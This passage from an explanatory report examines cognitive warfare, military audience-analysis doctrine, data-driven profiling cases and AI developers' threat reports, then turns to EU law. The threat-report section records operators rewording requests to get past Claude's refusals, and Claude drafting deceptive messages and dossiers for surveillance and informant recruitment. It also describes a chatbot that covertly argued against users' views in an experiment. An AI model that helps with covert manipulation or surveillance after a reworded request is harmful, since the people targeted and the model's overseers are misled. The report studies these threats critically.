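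Random assignment also removes what may be an operator's most important decision, whom to approach. Suppose that 50 of a base's 1,000 employees would consider passing on documents, and that an operator has time for long conversations with 20 people. Twenty chosen at random would include one such employee on average. Choosing them with a profile that tripled the proportion would raise the average to three, even if all 20 received the same message. An experiment that compared tailored and untailored messages would show no benefit from this profile.

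## What military documents say about cognitive warfare

Armed forces have long tried to work out whom to approach and what to say to them. In recent years many officers and officials have called this task cognitive warfare, a term for efforts to affect how opponents perceive, reason and decide. Definitions vary between organisations, and some public texts on the subject have more authority than others. Doctrine is approved guidance that forces follow, while a concept is a proposal for future practice that may later become doctrine. Defence scientists also publish research reports, and officers and advisers write articles that represent only their own views. The boldest claims about what machines can infer come from these articles, so readers can easily mistake one expert's speculation for an army's plans.

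### How the US Army analyses an audience

The United States has published unusually detailed guidance on studying an audience. The U.S. Army's *Influence Process Activity* (2024) tells soldiers how to analyse foreign groups and individuals before trying to influence them. This technical manual supplements the Army's doctrine on psychological operations, which the armed forces also call military information support operations. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-13.2* (2011), older doctrine for all the services, puts target audience analysis after planning and before developing messages. The Army divides this analysis into eight steps.

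| Step | What the analyst works out |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify and refine target audiences | Who engages in the behaviour, and who influences those people |
| 2. Determine achievability | Whether they could do what the operation wants, and how much it would help |
| 3. Identify conditions | Why they behave as they do now |
| 4. Identify vulnerabilities | Which causes and effects of the behaviour the operation could use to change it |
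| 5. Determine susceptibility | How open they are to influence |
| 6. Determine accessibility | Which channels would reach them |
| 7. Develop arguments | What to tell them, and what actions would support the message |
| 8. Refine assessment criteria | How to tell whether their behaviour has changed |

The manual illustrates the early steps with an invented conflict between the Red, White and Blue Tribes, in which the objective is to reduce sectarian violence. Analysts ask who carries out the attacks and who has influence over the attackers. They use the answers to narrow "Red Tribe" down to particular militias, their full-time and reserve fighters, the fighters' families and named religious leaders.

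They then choose one behaviour for one audience, such as desertion for the reserve fighters of one militia. The behaviour must be specific enough for observers to count, which rules out aims such as "become less hostile". The fighters have a good deal of control over whether they desert, though they may not think so, and their leaders may force them to come back. Even so, desertions could noticeably reduce the violence, and the manual rates this audience three out of five for achievability. Blue Tribe militias take part in only 10% of the violence, so they would rank lower even if every member could be persuaded to stop.

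The third step is to look for the causes and rewards of the current behaviour. Causes can be external, such as police brutality, or internal, such as distrust of the government. Rewards include money, prestige and revenge. A man who plants bombs for money and one who plants them to avenge his brother might have identical personality scores, but the same offer would probably not stop both.

For all of this, the analyst mostly needs to know people's circumstances, motives and position in a group, and does not need a Big Five profile. The Army warns that even people in a well-defined demographic set, such as factory workers aged 21 to 35, may share few motives or experiences.

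The manual describes a path from awareness through understanding, attitude, preference and intention to behaviour. Most of the persuasion experiments described earlier measured attitude, which is only halfway along that path. Coercion can produce behaviour more directly, but the Army considers the resulting changes the least lasting because people are likely to revert once the threat is gone.

The Army describes forecasts of behaviour as probability estimates, which improve as soldiers observe more but never become certain, and it tells analysts to convey their uncertainty to commanders. It blames past failures on uncontrolled variables, inattention to people's routines and ignorance of history. It suggests social media analytics as one source of information, but the final judgments depend on the analyst's experience and intuition.

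Intuition is also sometimes wrong, and the Army doesn't say how often. Checking whether behaviour changed helps, but a fighter who deserts after reading a leaflet may have left because of the harvest or a quarrel with his commander. The manual says that cause and effect become harder to separate as more things influence an audience. Without a comparison group, soldiers often have to guess what caused a change.

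### NATO's definition and its scientists' report

NATO's existing doctrine also calls for predictions, but about groups. *AJP-10.1 Information Operations* (2023) has staff assess the information environment so they can "predict the cognitive impact of activity" and track the behaviour of "audience groupings".

NATO's approved Cognitive Warfare Concept defines cognitive warfare as "the fight for cognitive superiority", which roughly means understanding a situation and making decisions better than the opponent does. According to NATO Allied Command Transformation, which develops the alliance's future methods, the fight consists of "deliberate, synchronized military and non-military activities" to gain, maintain and protect an advantage. It can take place in peace, crisis or war. An exploratory version from 2023 instead defined cognitive warfare as activities that affect attitudes and behaviour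 by influencing, protecting or disrupting cognition.

*Cognitive Warfare*, a 2025 report by NATO's Chief Scientist, describes cognitive warfare as an attempt to sway or disturb people's decisions by exploiting the way they think. It lists seven areas scientists need to study, including neuroscience, behavioural science, culture and the methods adversaries use. The report is neither doctrine nor a concept, and it carries a disclaimer that it does not represent NATO's official position. By April 2025, NATO's science organisation had set up 20 research activities on the subject, but only six were suitable for public release. The public texts may therefore give an incomplete picture of what NATO's researchers think machines can infer.

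The report also distinguishes cognitive warfare from psychological operations, which address approved audiences and have specific objectives. According to the report, cognitive warfare need not have a specific audience, and those who wage it may not know what behaviour will result. On that view, someone could wage it without profiling anyone, for example by flooding a country with contradictory stories.

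Individual profiles play a larger part in articles. *The Brain Is Both the Target and the Weapon* (Krewson, 2025) is a personal view published in a NATO magazine by Tanna Krewson, the architect of NATO's Concept. Krewson imagines an operator with access to the heart rate, stress levels and sleep patterns recorded by someone's smartwatch. The operator could tell when that person was most vulnerable and send emotional messages then, such as late at night or after a fight with a spouse. Krewson thinks this future "could well be tomorrow" but cites no test of it. A watch may detect a racing heart, but the cause could be anger, excitement or exercise.

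*Cognitive Warfare 2026* (Giordano, 2026), an essay for the US National Defense University, is also a personal view. Giordano is concerned that AI can divide populations into small segments for "psychographic and behavioral targeting" and adjust stories in real time. Giordano wants cognitive operations judged by durable changes in how people think and behave rather than by how many people a message reaches. That standard is demanding, because much of the opinion change in the persuasion experiments faded within months. The essay gives no accuracy figures for the profiling.

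### Does NATO only defend?

In the foreword to the 2025 report, the Chief Scientist calls for investment in the ability to "defend against and conduct Cognitive Warfare". The report later describes the studies behind it as taking "a purely defensive posture". Both statements can be true if the foreword is about the alliance's ambitions and the later passage is about its research. But the report also lists degrading adversaries' capabilities as one of three main functions, alongside improving cognition and building resilience. Degrading capabilities could mean exposing a network of fake accounts or attacking the people who run it.

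In 2024, NATO's Allied Command Transformation presented the Cognitive Warfare Concept mainly as a way to strengthen resilience, protect decisions from manipulation and deter foreign interference. The command also referred to "proactively shaping the information environment", which need not be defensive.

In Small Wars Journal's *Sovereign Shield, Alliance Sword* (2026), Krewson and Peter Clarke, a main author of NATO's strategic communications doctrine, argue for going on the offensive. They think officers misread the doctrine as an instruction to wait for false stories and rebut them. In their view, a rebuttal lets the opponent choose the subject and the timing.

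The main example is the British response to the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, in Salisbury in 2018. Britain quickly released intelligence that identified Russian military intelligence as responsible, and almost 30 countries expelled more than 150 Russian diplomats and intelligence officers. After the murder of Alexander Litvinenko in London in 2006, Britain took nearly a decade to release its evidence, and the international response was muted. The faster release may explain the stronger response, but relations with Russia had become much worse between the two attacks, so allies might have reacted more strongly in 2018 anyway.

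Krewson and Clarke propose a "Sovereign Shield", in which each country's civilian institutions would defend domestic opinion, and an "Alliance Sword", a collective military effort aimed at adversaries. The Sword's messages would be true and openly attributed, and it could deceive only military opponents. NATO members would agree the limits in advance so that staff could act without seeking consensus each time, much as pilots intercept aircraft over the Baltic without consulting every ally. Its specialists would need to understand why a story takes hold in one society and fails in another, which requires knowledge of cultures and groups more than profiles of individuals.

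The two authors answer the worry that NATO would become like its adversaries by contrasting open disclosure with covert manipulation. They accept that scholars disagree about escalation, but regard exposing an opponent's activities as one of the less provocative options. They also concede that the evidence that influence operations of any kind work is "thin". Releasing intelligence before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine did not stop the invasion. They would therefore judge success by whether an adversary has to spend more effort policing its own information space, not by whether many people change their minds.

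This goal is more realistic, but it isn't easy to measure. Authoritarian governments censor information whether or not NATO is speaking to their citizens. To show that the "Sword" works, NATO would have to estimate how much of the censorship effort its own messages caused, and Krewson and Clarke do not explain how it could do that.

### Is the term stretched too far?

Two political scientists in Hamburg, Christoph Deppe and Gary Schaal, assessed the 2023 version of NATO's Concept in a 2024 article. ComplexDiscovery's *Invisible by Design* summarises their criticism as "conceptual stretching", meaning that a term covers too much to distinguish one thing from another. The 2023 version included physical force, newspapers, social media, deepfakes and possible weapons against the nervous system. Its intended effects ranged from slowing military decisions to dividing whole societies.

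Deppe and Schaal thought these parts fitted together fairly well, but they worried that the result overlapped heavily with hybrid warfare, which combines military, political, economic and other methods, and that researchers would struggle to identify a clear real-world case. For research, they proposed a narrower test that requires an attempt to change cognition, a hostile contest between powers, and the use of technology. They also suggested treating cognitive warfare as one tactic within hybrid warfare.

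In reply to the hybrid warfare objection, Krewson and Clarke say that hybrid warfare describes how attackers combine their methods, while cognitive warfare describes what they are aiming at. If a commander destroys a bridge to cut a supply route, any effect on public confidence is a by-product. If the commander destroys it to convince people that their government can't protect them, the attack is cognitive warfare.

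That distinction is clear to the commander, who knows why the bridge was chosen, but everyone else who sees the explosion has to infer its purpose. The reply clarifies the definition but doesn't solve the problem of identifying cases.

Krewson and Clarke also insist that cognitive warfare is the fight itself, not something a state does, just as submarine warfare is the fight and not the torpedo used in it. The blog 360isr objects to this claim in *Cognitive Warfare Is Something You Do*, pointing out that NATO's 2023 definition refers to "activities". Part of the newer definition does too. The disagreement may affect which staff get money and authority, but it makes little difference to what anyone can infer about Ilse.

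Other critics doubt that cognitive warfare is new. Armstrong (2025), in *Cognitive Warfare Fails the Cognitive Test*, argues that non-military aggression of this kind was already familiar at the start of the Cold War. Nilsson, Haga and Hellström, of the Swedish Defence Research Agency, accept that the term may repackage old practices, but think it may also serve a political function by drawing attention to forms of influence overshadowed in recent decades. Krewson agrees that governments have manipulated opinion for centuries, but considers the speed, reach and growing knowledge of human behaviour new. In June 2026, Small Wars Journal's *Cognitive Warfare at the Crossroads* was still discussing whether the term means more than psychological operations with better tools.

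Žilinčík (2026), in *Cognitive warfare*, makes two deeper objections. One is that war requires violence on both sides, so calling propaganda "warfare" misdescribes the threat and encourages governments to overreact. The other is that writers on cognitive warfare seldom explain how a changed thought leads to a changed action. Frightened people tend to seek safety, for example, while humiliated people may seek revenge. Žilinčík would therefore speak of "fear-based" or "anger-based" subversion, depending on the emotion an opponent is trying to provoke. These labels are more precise, but to apply them an analyst would have to find out what people felt, which is hard to infer from faces, voices or posts.

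Some definitions of cognitive warfare make tailoring essential. In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Assessing “Cognitive Warfare”*, the military scholar Frank Hoffman starts his definition with "targeted and tailored messages" and other nonviolent methods used against decision-makers or the general population. Cognitive warfare in this sense nearly always involves some knowledge of the recipient, though it may involve none under the NATO scientists' definition. A claim that cognitive warfare depends on profiling can therefore be true by definition, without any evidence that profiling works.

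### The Pentagon's missing definition

According to the blog Station HYPO, a US Senate committee complained that "definitional ambiguity" about cognitive warfare was contributing to a lack of strategic clarity. The defence authorisation act for 2026 then required the Pentagon to define the term by March 31, relate it to existing doctrine and identify the organisations responsible for it, according to *Cognitive Warfare*, a January 2026 article in Small Wars Journal by two retired US Army officers and a retired Navy officer. The Pentagon also had to assess the value of "narrative intelligence", or intelligence about the story an adversary is trying to build. *Cognitive Warfare* recommended adapting the NATO Chief Scientist's report instead of starting again.

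The deadline passed, and no public definition had appeared by the time Robert Green, an independent researcher, wrote *Cognitive Warfare Runs on Data*, published in Small Wars Journal in September 2026. The Pentagon may have given Congress an answer in private.

On April 3, The Washington Times (2026) reported that the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office was launching an initiative to wage cognitive warfare. Sam Gray, a technology chief at the office, said the aim was to disrupt the thinking of "an adversary or person" and influence what they perceive and do. In June, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Cammack, 2026) proposed that the Pentagon write a strategy against foreign malign influence "in the cognitive domain". The proposal shows that the term was still in use in Congress, but not that anyone had agreed on its meaning.

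Green makes profiling central to the definition of cognitive warfare, describing a contest to shape a population's perceptions and decisions "through the profiling of personal data", with an accuracy that mass propaganda could never achieve. Green points to data thefts attributed to Chinese state actors, including those at the US government's personnel office, the insurer Anthem, the credit agency Equifax and the hotel company Marriott. Green compares stolen data to ammunition and AI models to the system that delivers it, and warns that a profile of a 14-year-old could one day help an adversary target a defence engineer or an officer.

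Stolen records could help an adversary find people with access to secrets. Green also assumes that they make messages much more effective, but cites no experiment that tests this. A profile of a teenager's attitudes might be badly out of date by the time the teenager becomes an officer. The proposed defences, such as restricting bulk transfers of personal data and improving encryption, would be worthwhile even if tailored messages barely worked.

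### China and Russia

Chinese military writers use the term "cognitive domain operations" for efforts to influence what people perceive, feel and decide. NATO Allied Command Transformation describes the Chinese approach as using public opinion, psychological operations and legal influence to achieve victory. These three methods correspond to the older Chinese idea of the "three warfares". In 2023 a paper from the Chinese Air Force's Early Warning Academy set out six stages of cognitive domain operations, starting with a profile of the audience. A military academy paper is better evidence of what is being proposed than of what commanders have adopted.

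The clearest Chinese example of machine inference in NATO's account is the monitoring of China's own troops. NATO Allied Command Transformation describes smart bracelets, part of an "Intelligent Psychological Monitoring System", that record soldiers' facial information, emotional changes and psychological states to determine whether they are fit for combat. The description comes from a competitor of China and includes no accuracy figure.

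An army can monitor its own soldiers more easily than it can judge a foreign stranger from a single post, because it can learn what is normal for each soldier. It can also ask soldiers how they feel, although a soldier who fears being declared unfit has a reason to lie. Leaked documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy, which Krewson also discusses, concern foreign audiences but are not military doctrine.

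The Russian idea most often cited is reflexive control, which Soviet researchers developed during the Cold War. It means giving opponents information that leads them to choose, apparently freely, what the other side wants. According to *AI, ML and Cognitive Warfare*, the idea assumes that people respond predictably to particular information under conditions such as time pressure or data overload.

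Suppose a commander has to defend two bridges with one reserve unit, and the attacker plans to cross at the southern bridge. The attacker sends a few vehicles north and fills the radio with talk of crossing there. The commander weighs the evidence and sends the reserve north. Nobody forced the decision, and it was reasonable given what the commander could see.

For this to work, the attacker needs a model of what the commander can see, which sources they trust, what they want to protect and how they choose between the bridges. It must also include the commander's model of the attacker, because a commander who expects a trick might take the noise in the north as a sign that the real crossing will be in the south.

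Small uncertainties in such a model compound quickly. If the attacker has an 80% chance of being right about each of four points, and the errors are independent, the chance of being right about all four is 41%. The attacker may be able to simplify the problem by leaving the commander little time or few options. Knowing the commander's training and orders might then be more useful than knowing their personality.

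Spreading doubt requires a much simpler model of the audience. Krewson and Clarke write that Russia offered dozens of incompatible explanations for the Salisbury poisoning, including that the British had staged the attack. Russia wanted to make the truth seem unknowable, and it could do that without knowing which readers were anxious or agreeable.

Such campaigns can also easily get too much credit. After the 2013 chemical attack in Ghouta, Syria, Russian outlets spread doubt about who was responsible, and the United States eventually accepted a Russian-brokered deal instead of launching strikes. Krewson presents this as a clear success for cognitive warfare. But President Obama had other reasons to hesitate, since the British Parliament had voted against taking part and many members of the US Congress were reluctant. Žilinčík adds that Russia planned its 2022 invasion of Ukraine with a similarly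 broad idea of war, and its army performed poorly at first.

The more ambitious of these texts assume much greater accuracy than researchers have measured. Models have often judged personality and felt emotion poorly, and in the largest experiments personal data made political conversations only slightly more persuasive. The US Army's method depends more on facts such as a person's job and contacts, some of which models infer much better. But it also depends on motives, and there is no comparable evidence that models infer those accurately.

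## What has been seen in use

Public evidence about real operations comes mainly from documents and from AI companies. Leaked or seized documents show what an organisation intended or what it told customers, and procurement documents show what a buyer wanted. AI developers also publish threat reports about accounts they have banned, which show what people tried to do with those developers' models. There are few measurements of what an operation's targets then did or believed, which are needed to tell whether it worked. Ideally, these would compare the targets with similar people who were not targeted.

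### Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica advertised that it held up to 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults and could use personality to tailor political messages. After a former employee told the press how the company had used Facebook data, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, searched its London offices in March 2018 and took computers and documents, which allowed officials to compare the company's advertising with its files.

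Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, collected the Facebook data in 2014 through an app with a personality questionnaire. The US Federal Trade Commission found that 250,000 to 270,000 Americans used the app, which also gathered data on 50 to 65 million of their Facebook friends. Kogan used the questionnaire answers to train a model that estimated the friends' personalities from their Likes, much as Kosinski and colleagues had done. Cambridge Analytica received the scores matched to American voter records.

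In October 2020 the Information Commissioner reported that the figure of 5,000 data points was probably exaggerated, and that the company had mostly used well-known methods and widely available software. Its models had some success with people whose data they were trained on, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. In internal messages, staff doubted the predictions and worried that the company's publicity did not match its work.

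Kogan said in 2018 that the scores were six times as likely to be wrong on all five traits as to be right on all five. He had an interest in making the data sound harmless, and the ratio is less damning than it seems. A program that guessed at random whether people were low, medium or high on each trait would get all five wrong 32 times as often as all five right.

Neither regulator measured whether the profiles changed any votes. Company executives had already conceded in 2017 that they had not used personality profiles in Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, the company's best-known work. The case is good evidence that a firm could obtain data on tens of millions of people without their knowledge, but it does little to show that the firm could then influence them.

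### The GoLaxy documents

In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University released findings from nearly 400 pages of internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reported that the company seemed to be using generative AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. *The GoLaxy Revelations* (Rozenshtein, Benson and colleagues, 2025), a podcast with the researchers from the law and national security website Lawfare, describes a "Smart Propaganda System" that collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and runs invented online characters.

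The Vanderbilt researchers said the profiles were meant to cover a person's values, beliefs, emotional tendencies and vulnerabilities, so that the system could tailor messages to that person. They also said GoLaxy had compiled material on at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and opinion leaders. GoLaxy told The New York Times that it had built no bot network or psychological profiling tool and had done no work on elections or Hong Kong. It said its products relied mainly on open-source data and did not specifically collect data on US officials.

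The documents leave important points unconfirmed. A file on a senator could consist mostly of voting records and press cuttings, which take no psychological insight to collect. No public test has measured how accurate the profiles were, and no public evidence shows that GoLaxy used them to send tailored messages to the Americans on its list. Companies also describe their products in flattering terms when they want to sell them. The security blogger Krypt3ia (2026), in *China's cognitive war machine*, discusses GoLaxy among several Chinese firms and cautions that selling such technology does not prove that a company runs covert operations.

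Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency who now directs a Vanderbilt institute, told reporters that influence operations could now develop and deliver material with unprecedented efficiency, speed and scale. He may well be right, but a system that produces messages quickly can still be wrong about their recipients.

### What developers found on their own services

AI companies can see what users ask their models to do, which gives them better evidence than a sales brochure. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes several users with apparent links to the Chinese government. Two wanted help with plans or proposals for monitoring systems, but neither asked the model to do the monitoring. One asked ChatGPT to help with plans and promotional material for a "probe" that would scan social media for extremist, ethnic, religious and political content. The other wanted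 a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by "high-risk" people connected with the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China.

Other users asked ChatGPT who was funding an X account critical of the Chinese government, and who had organised a petition in Mongolia. The model returned only public information, which answered neither question. OpenAI banned the accounts but could not verify whether any Chinese agency had used the proposed systems.

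Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity between December 2025 and August 2026. In many of its cases, operators went further and had Claude, Anthropic's model, do the analysis. Anthropic banned the accounts in every case. The table lists the operators as Anthropic identified them.

| Operator | What Claude was used for | What is known of the result |
|---|---|---|
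| S2T, a surveillance company | Estimating Iranian and Gulf users' location, social group and politics from their posts | Still a pilot; no sign of use against real targets |
| Suspected contractor for Chinese state security | Choosing and approaching possible informants in Syria | Anthropic does not report whether anyone agreed |
| Chinese police and state security users | Reports on dissidents; naming ten private citizens for "control" | Claude refused one request, then complied when asked differently |
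| Two Iranian security units | Analysing 155,216 tweets and naming 39 opposition accounts | Claude refused explicit profiling but helped build surveillance tools |
| Turkish technology company | Profiling Malaysian voters in all 222 constituencies | No sign that the campaign spread among real users |
| Iranian opposition group in exile | Dossiers on dozens of people inside Iran | Anthropic could not confirm how much genuine engagement it drew |
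| Operator working for UAE officials | Files on 18 members of the European Parliament, and on journalists | Anthropic could not confirm that the files reached their intended readers |

The Syrian case comes closest to what an operator might try with Ilse. The targets were Uyghur fighters who had joined the new Syrian army, and the operator wanted to recruit people who might have access to their units. The operator gave Claude material from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and used it to help find people who were short of money, separated from their families or losing faith in their cause. The operator also looked for people with relatives still in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region, because Chinese authorities could put pressure on those relatives.

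Claude then drafted messages in Syrian Arabic, translated the replies as they arrived, and advised on how convincing the deception was. The operator, who spoke no Arabic, offered money for reports on the Uyghur units. Claude refused some requests, including help with covert interrogation. Anthropic had only low confidence that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security.

The Iranian opposition operation, which Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, drew on private conversations. Its members had an AI agent study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, imitate him and talk to his contacts in Iran. They then used 51,944 archived messages to compile what Anthropic calls "psychographic dossiers". Someone impersonating a friend can steer a conversation towards money, family or politics, and so may learn much more than an analyst reading a stranger's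 post.

Most of the details that Anthropic lists in these profiles are facts or political views, such as age, occupation, location, arrest history and party leaning. None are Big Five scores. That fits the earlier evidence that models infer facts better than personality, though operators may also have chosen facts because they were easier to act on. In another Chinese case, the operator's template for files on Catholic, Tibetan Buddhist and other religious figures had a field for exploitable leverage. A scandal or a relative within reach of the police would give an operator more leverage than a neuroticism score.

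Anthropic gives no accuracy figures for any of these profiles. The S2T operator asked for a confidence rating with each inference, but these ratings are only the model's own estimates unless someone checks them against known cases. If a model wrongly labels someone an opponent of the Iranian government, that person might be investigated, and the operator might never discover the error.

### What the threat reports miss

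Each developer sees only part of an operation. Anthropic can watch a campaign take shape on its service, but it relies on other companies, journalists and open-source research to learn what happens once the material leaves. Some of the figures come from the operators. The Malaysian platform's dashboards, for example, recorded millions of views for one official's account, a figure Anthropic could not verify. Because Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases, the selection doesn't show how common such uses are.

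OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to edit status reports that suggested the campaign had gone ahead without it. The reports described a much larger effort to silence critics in China and abroad, with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the operators' own computers.

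Developers know very little about what happens on computers that run models locally. In Mali, according to Anthropic, a consultant used Claude to write software for a state surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished platform uses a local model to produce dossiers. Banning the consultant stopped the design work but did not affect the system already installed.

An operator who needs only to sort posts by political leaning could use a small open-weight model from the start. Threat reports may therefore over-represent operators who needed a stronger model, were careless or did not expect to be monitored. They may also under-represent governments with the staff and hardware to manage without a commercial service.

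### The US special operations wish list

The developers' cases mostly concern foreign governments and private operators, but the US military wants related tools. *U.S. Wants AI Propaganda to "Suppress Dissenting Arguments"* (Biddle, 2025), an article in The Intercept, describes a US Special Operations Command document listing technology the command hoped to acquire within five to seven years. In one entry, the command asked for teams of AI agents with specialised roles to increase the scale of influence operations overseas. It wrote that the online environment moved too fast for its personnel, and that a suitable program could "control narratives and influence audiences in real time".

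In part of the request, the command asked for software that could examine the profiles and networks of people or groups trying to discredit its messages, then use what it found to write messages aimed at them. This wish list shows demand, but it does not establish that a supplier could deliver the software or that the command bought it.

Dan Lessard, a spokesman for the command, confirmed in 2025 that it was pursuing "cutting-edge, AI-enabled capabilities". He said that Pentagon rules required human oversight and decision-making, and that the command's online influence operations did not target the American public. It is hard to avoid reaching Americans on the open internet, where they can read messages meant for foreigners. Lessard also did not say how closely a person would review each message if the software was meant to respond faster than people can.

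Officials have since publicly described AI as a threat to their own forces. *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (Tucker, 2026) reported such a warning from a special operations leader in August. An official can hold that view and still want the tools, so the warning is weak evidence about what the command has bought or used.

### Where are the effects?

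In laboratory conversations, AI systems have beaten professional canvassers and champion debaters at persuasion. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, asks why so little of this ability is visible elsewhere. Campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of that. Polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, whereas Republicans might have done better than their polls if the advertisements had changed many minds late in the campaign.

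That comparison is evidence against an enormous effect, but it can't rule out a modest one. Polls miss by several points for many reasons, and Republicans might have done worse without the advertisements. An advertisement made with AI may also be a cheaper version of an ordinary one and not converse with viewers or use profiles of them.

Campaign chatbots resemble the laboratory experiments more closely. One campaign reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbot's text messages, and that 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. That is roughly two or three long conversations for every 1,000 voters targeted.

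Tadepalli's explanation is that participants in experiments give their attention freely, hold their views loosely and treat the AI as a trustworthy source. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested part of this in a field experiment with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, some participants used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation.

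Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. The quiet persuasion probably had less effect because few people spend much time discussing economic policy with a chatbot, or because arguments slipped into a conversation are weaker than a sustained case. Delivery was not the obstacle, since people were already using the chatbot. The experiment did not test psychological profiles, which an operator might use to find a subject the person does want to talk about.

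Delivery matters more to operators who have no audience, because good writing, whether by a person or a model, does not give them one. OpenAI's February 2026 report found that some AI-generated posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none, mainly because some of the accounts that posted them were more popular. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described an elaborate fake think tank that seemed to have reached relatively few people. Anthropic found the widest genuine reach where state media broadcast the material, as when a Russian operation in the Central African Republic used a local radio station.

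Tadepalli also points out that none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report, from 2024, scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far material spreads. Later ratings weaken this part of the argument. Anthropic rated the Central African operation at 4, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated a Russian operation in Latin America at 5, the first time OpenAI had given that rating.

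But AI-written persuasion does not seem to explain the Latin American operation's reach. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* calls the operation "Dark Clark", after Mia Clark, the invented person who fronted its research centre. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write internal reports to a superior. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that much of the centre's published work was original research by local employees who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The Breakout Scale does not measure whether anyone believed the material.

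Some operators may not need people to believe their stories. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), two Clemson University researchers discuss a study that followed invented stories about Ukraine's president from social media into Google searches. The stories came from a Russian campaign known as Storm-1516. Searches measure behaviour, so they are stronger evidence of an effect than a count of posts, but the effect is on attention rather than belief. People may search for a story because they believe it, doubt it or are curious about it.

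*Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026), a review of the field, is similarly divided. It finds that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that whether the campaigns influence public opinion remains in question. Threat reports support the finding about quantity and quality well, since they show small teams doing work that used to need translators, analysts and programmers. An operation that costs less can also be worthwhile even if its effect is smaller.

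However, an attempt to recruit one clerk at a naval base would not show up in election results or polls, and both the operator and the clerk would have good reason to keep it secret. Low response rates also matter less in recruitment. A reply rate of 1.7% is poor for a campaign that needs thousands of votes, but an operator who approached 300 people at that rate would have about five conversations and might need only one to succeed. The campaign's rate may not hold for recruitment, where the message is more personal and the risk to the recipient much greater.

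Linch thinks people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity, and uses a broad definition of persuasion that includes deception, building relationships and capturing attention. Simon separates persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which deceives them. Most of the laboratory experiments tested something close to persuasion in Simon's sense. The operators in Syria and Iran used false identities, and at least one of them was looking for people under pressure, so those experiments may be a poor guide to the operators' chances of success.

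Secrecy makes these operations hard to measure. It is not evidence that they work, because operators who fail also keep quiet. Operators who report to a superior also have reason to exaggerate. Complete case files from prosecutors or defectors might eventually provide better evidence by showing how many people an operator profiled, approached and recruited. To measure the model's contribution, investigators would also need results from similar operations in which people chose the targets without it.

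## Legal limits on profiling and manipulation

No single law covers every stage of psychological profiling. Separate rules restrict what organisations may infer about people, how they may use those inferences, and who may buy the underlying data. Many of these rules do not apply when a state acts for military or security purposes. The EU has some of the most detailed rules, mostly in its AI Act of 2024 and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main law on personal data.

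The AI Act's bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*. They bind providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market or into use, and deployers, who use them for anything other than personal, non-professional activity. They also bind organisations outside the EU if the system's output is used in the EU. The highest fine for a company is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but left the earlier bans in place.

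### Emotions and beliefs read from bodies

Employers and schools in the EU may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, and providers may not sell it to them for that purpose. An employer that uses AI this way breaks the rule even if the supplier's terms prohibit such use, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*.

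The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the amended text, defines biometric data as personal data obtained by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Ilse's face and the sound of her voice can supply such data, but the words of her post can't. According to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices*, the Commission reads the ban as excluding emotion inferred from written text.

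An employer who measured the pitch of Ilse's voice note to find out whether she was upset would therefore break the law, but one who had a language model analyze her emails for the same purpose might not. This gap is large because words can reveal how positive someone feels at least as well as the sound of their voice can.

A court might close this gap. The ban refers to AI systems that infer emotions and does not use the defined term "emotion recognition system", so a lawyer could argue that it covers text. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and the EU Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the law means. But the Commission thinks the bans should be read narrowly because the fines are so high.

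Outside work and education, emotion recognition is legal but counts as "high-risk", which brings duties such as risk management and documentation. The July 2026 amendments postponed these duties to 2 December 2027. The Act does not ban AI lie detectors for police and border officials, but classes them as high-risk too.

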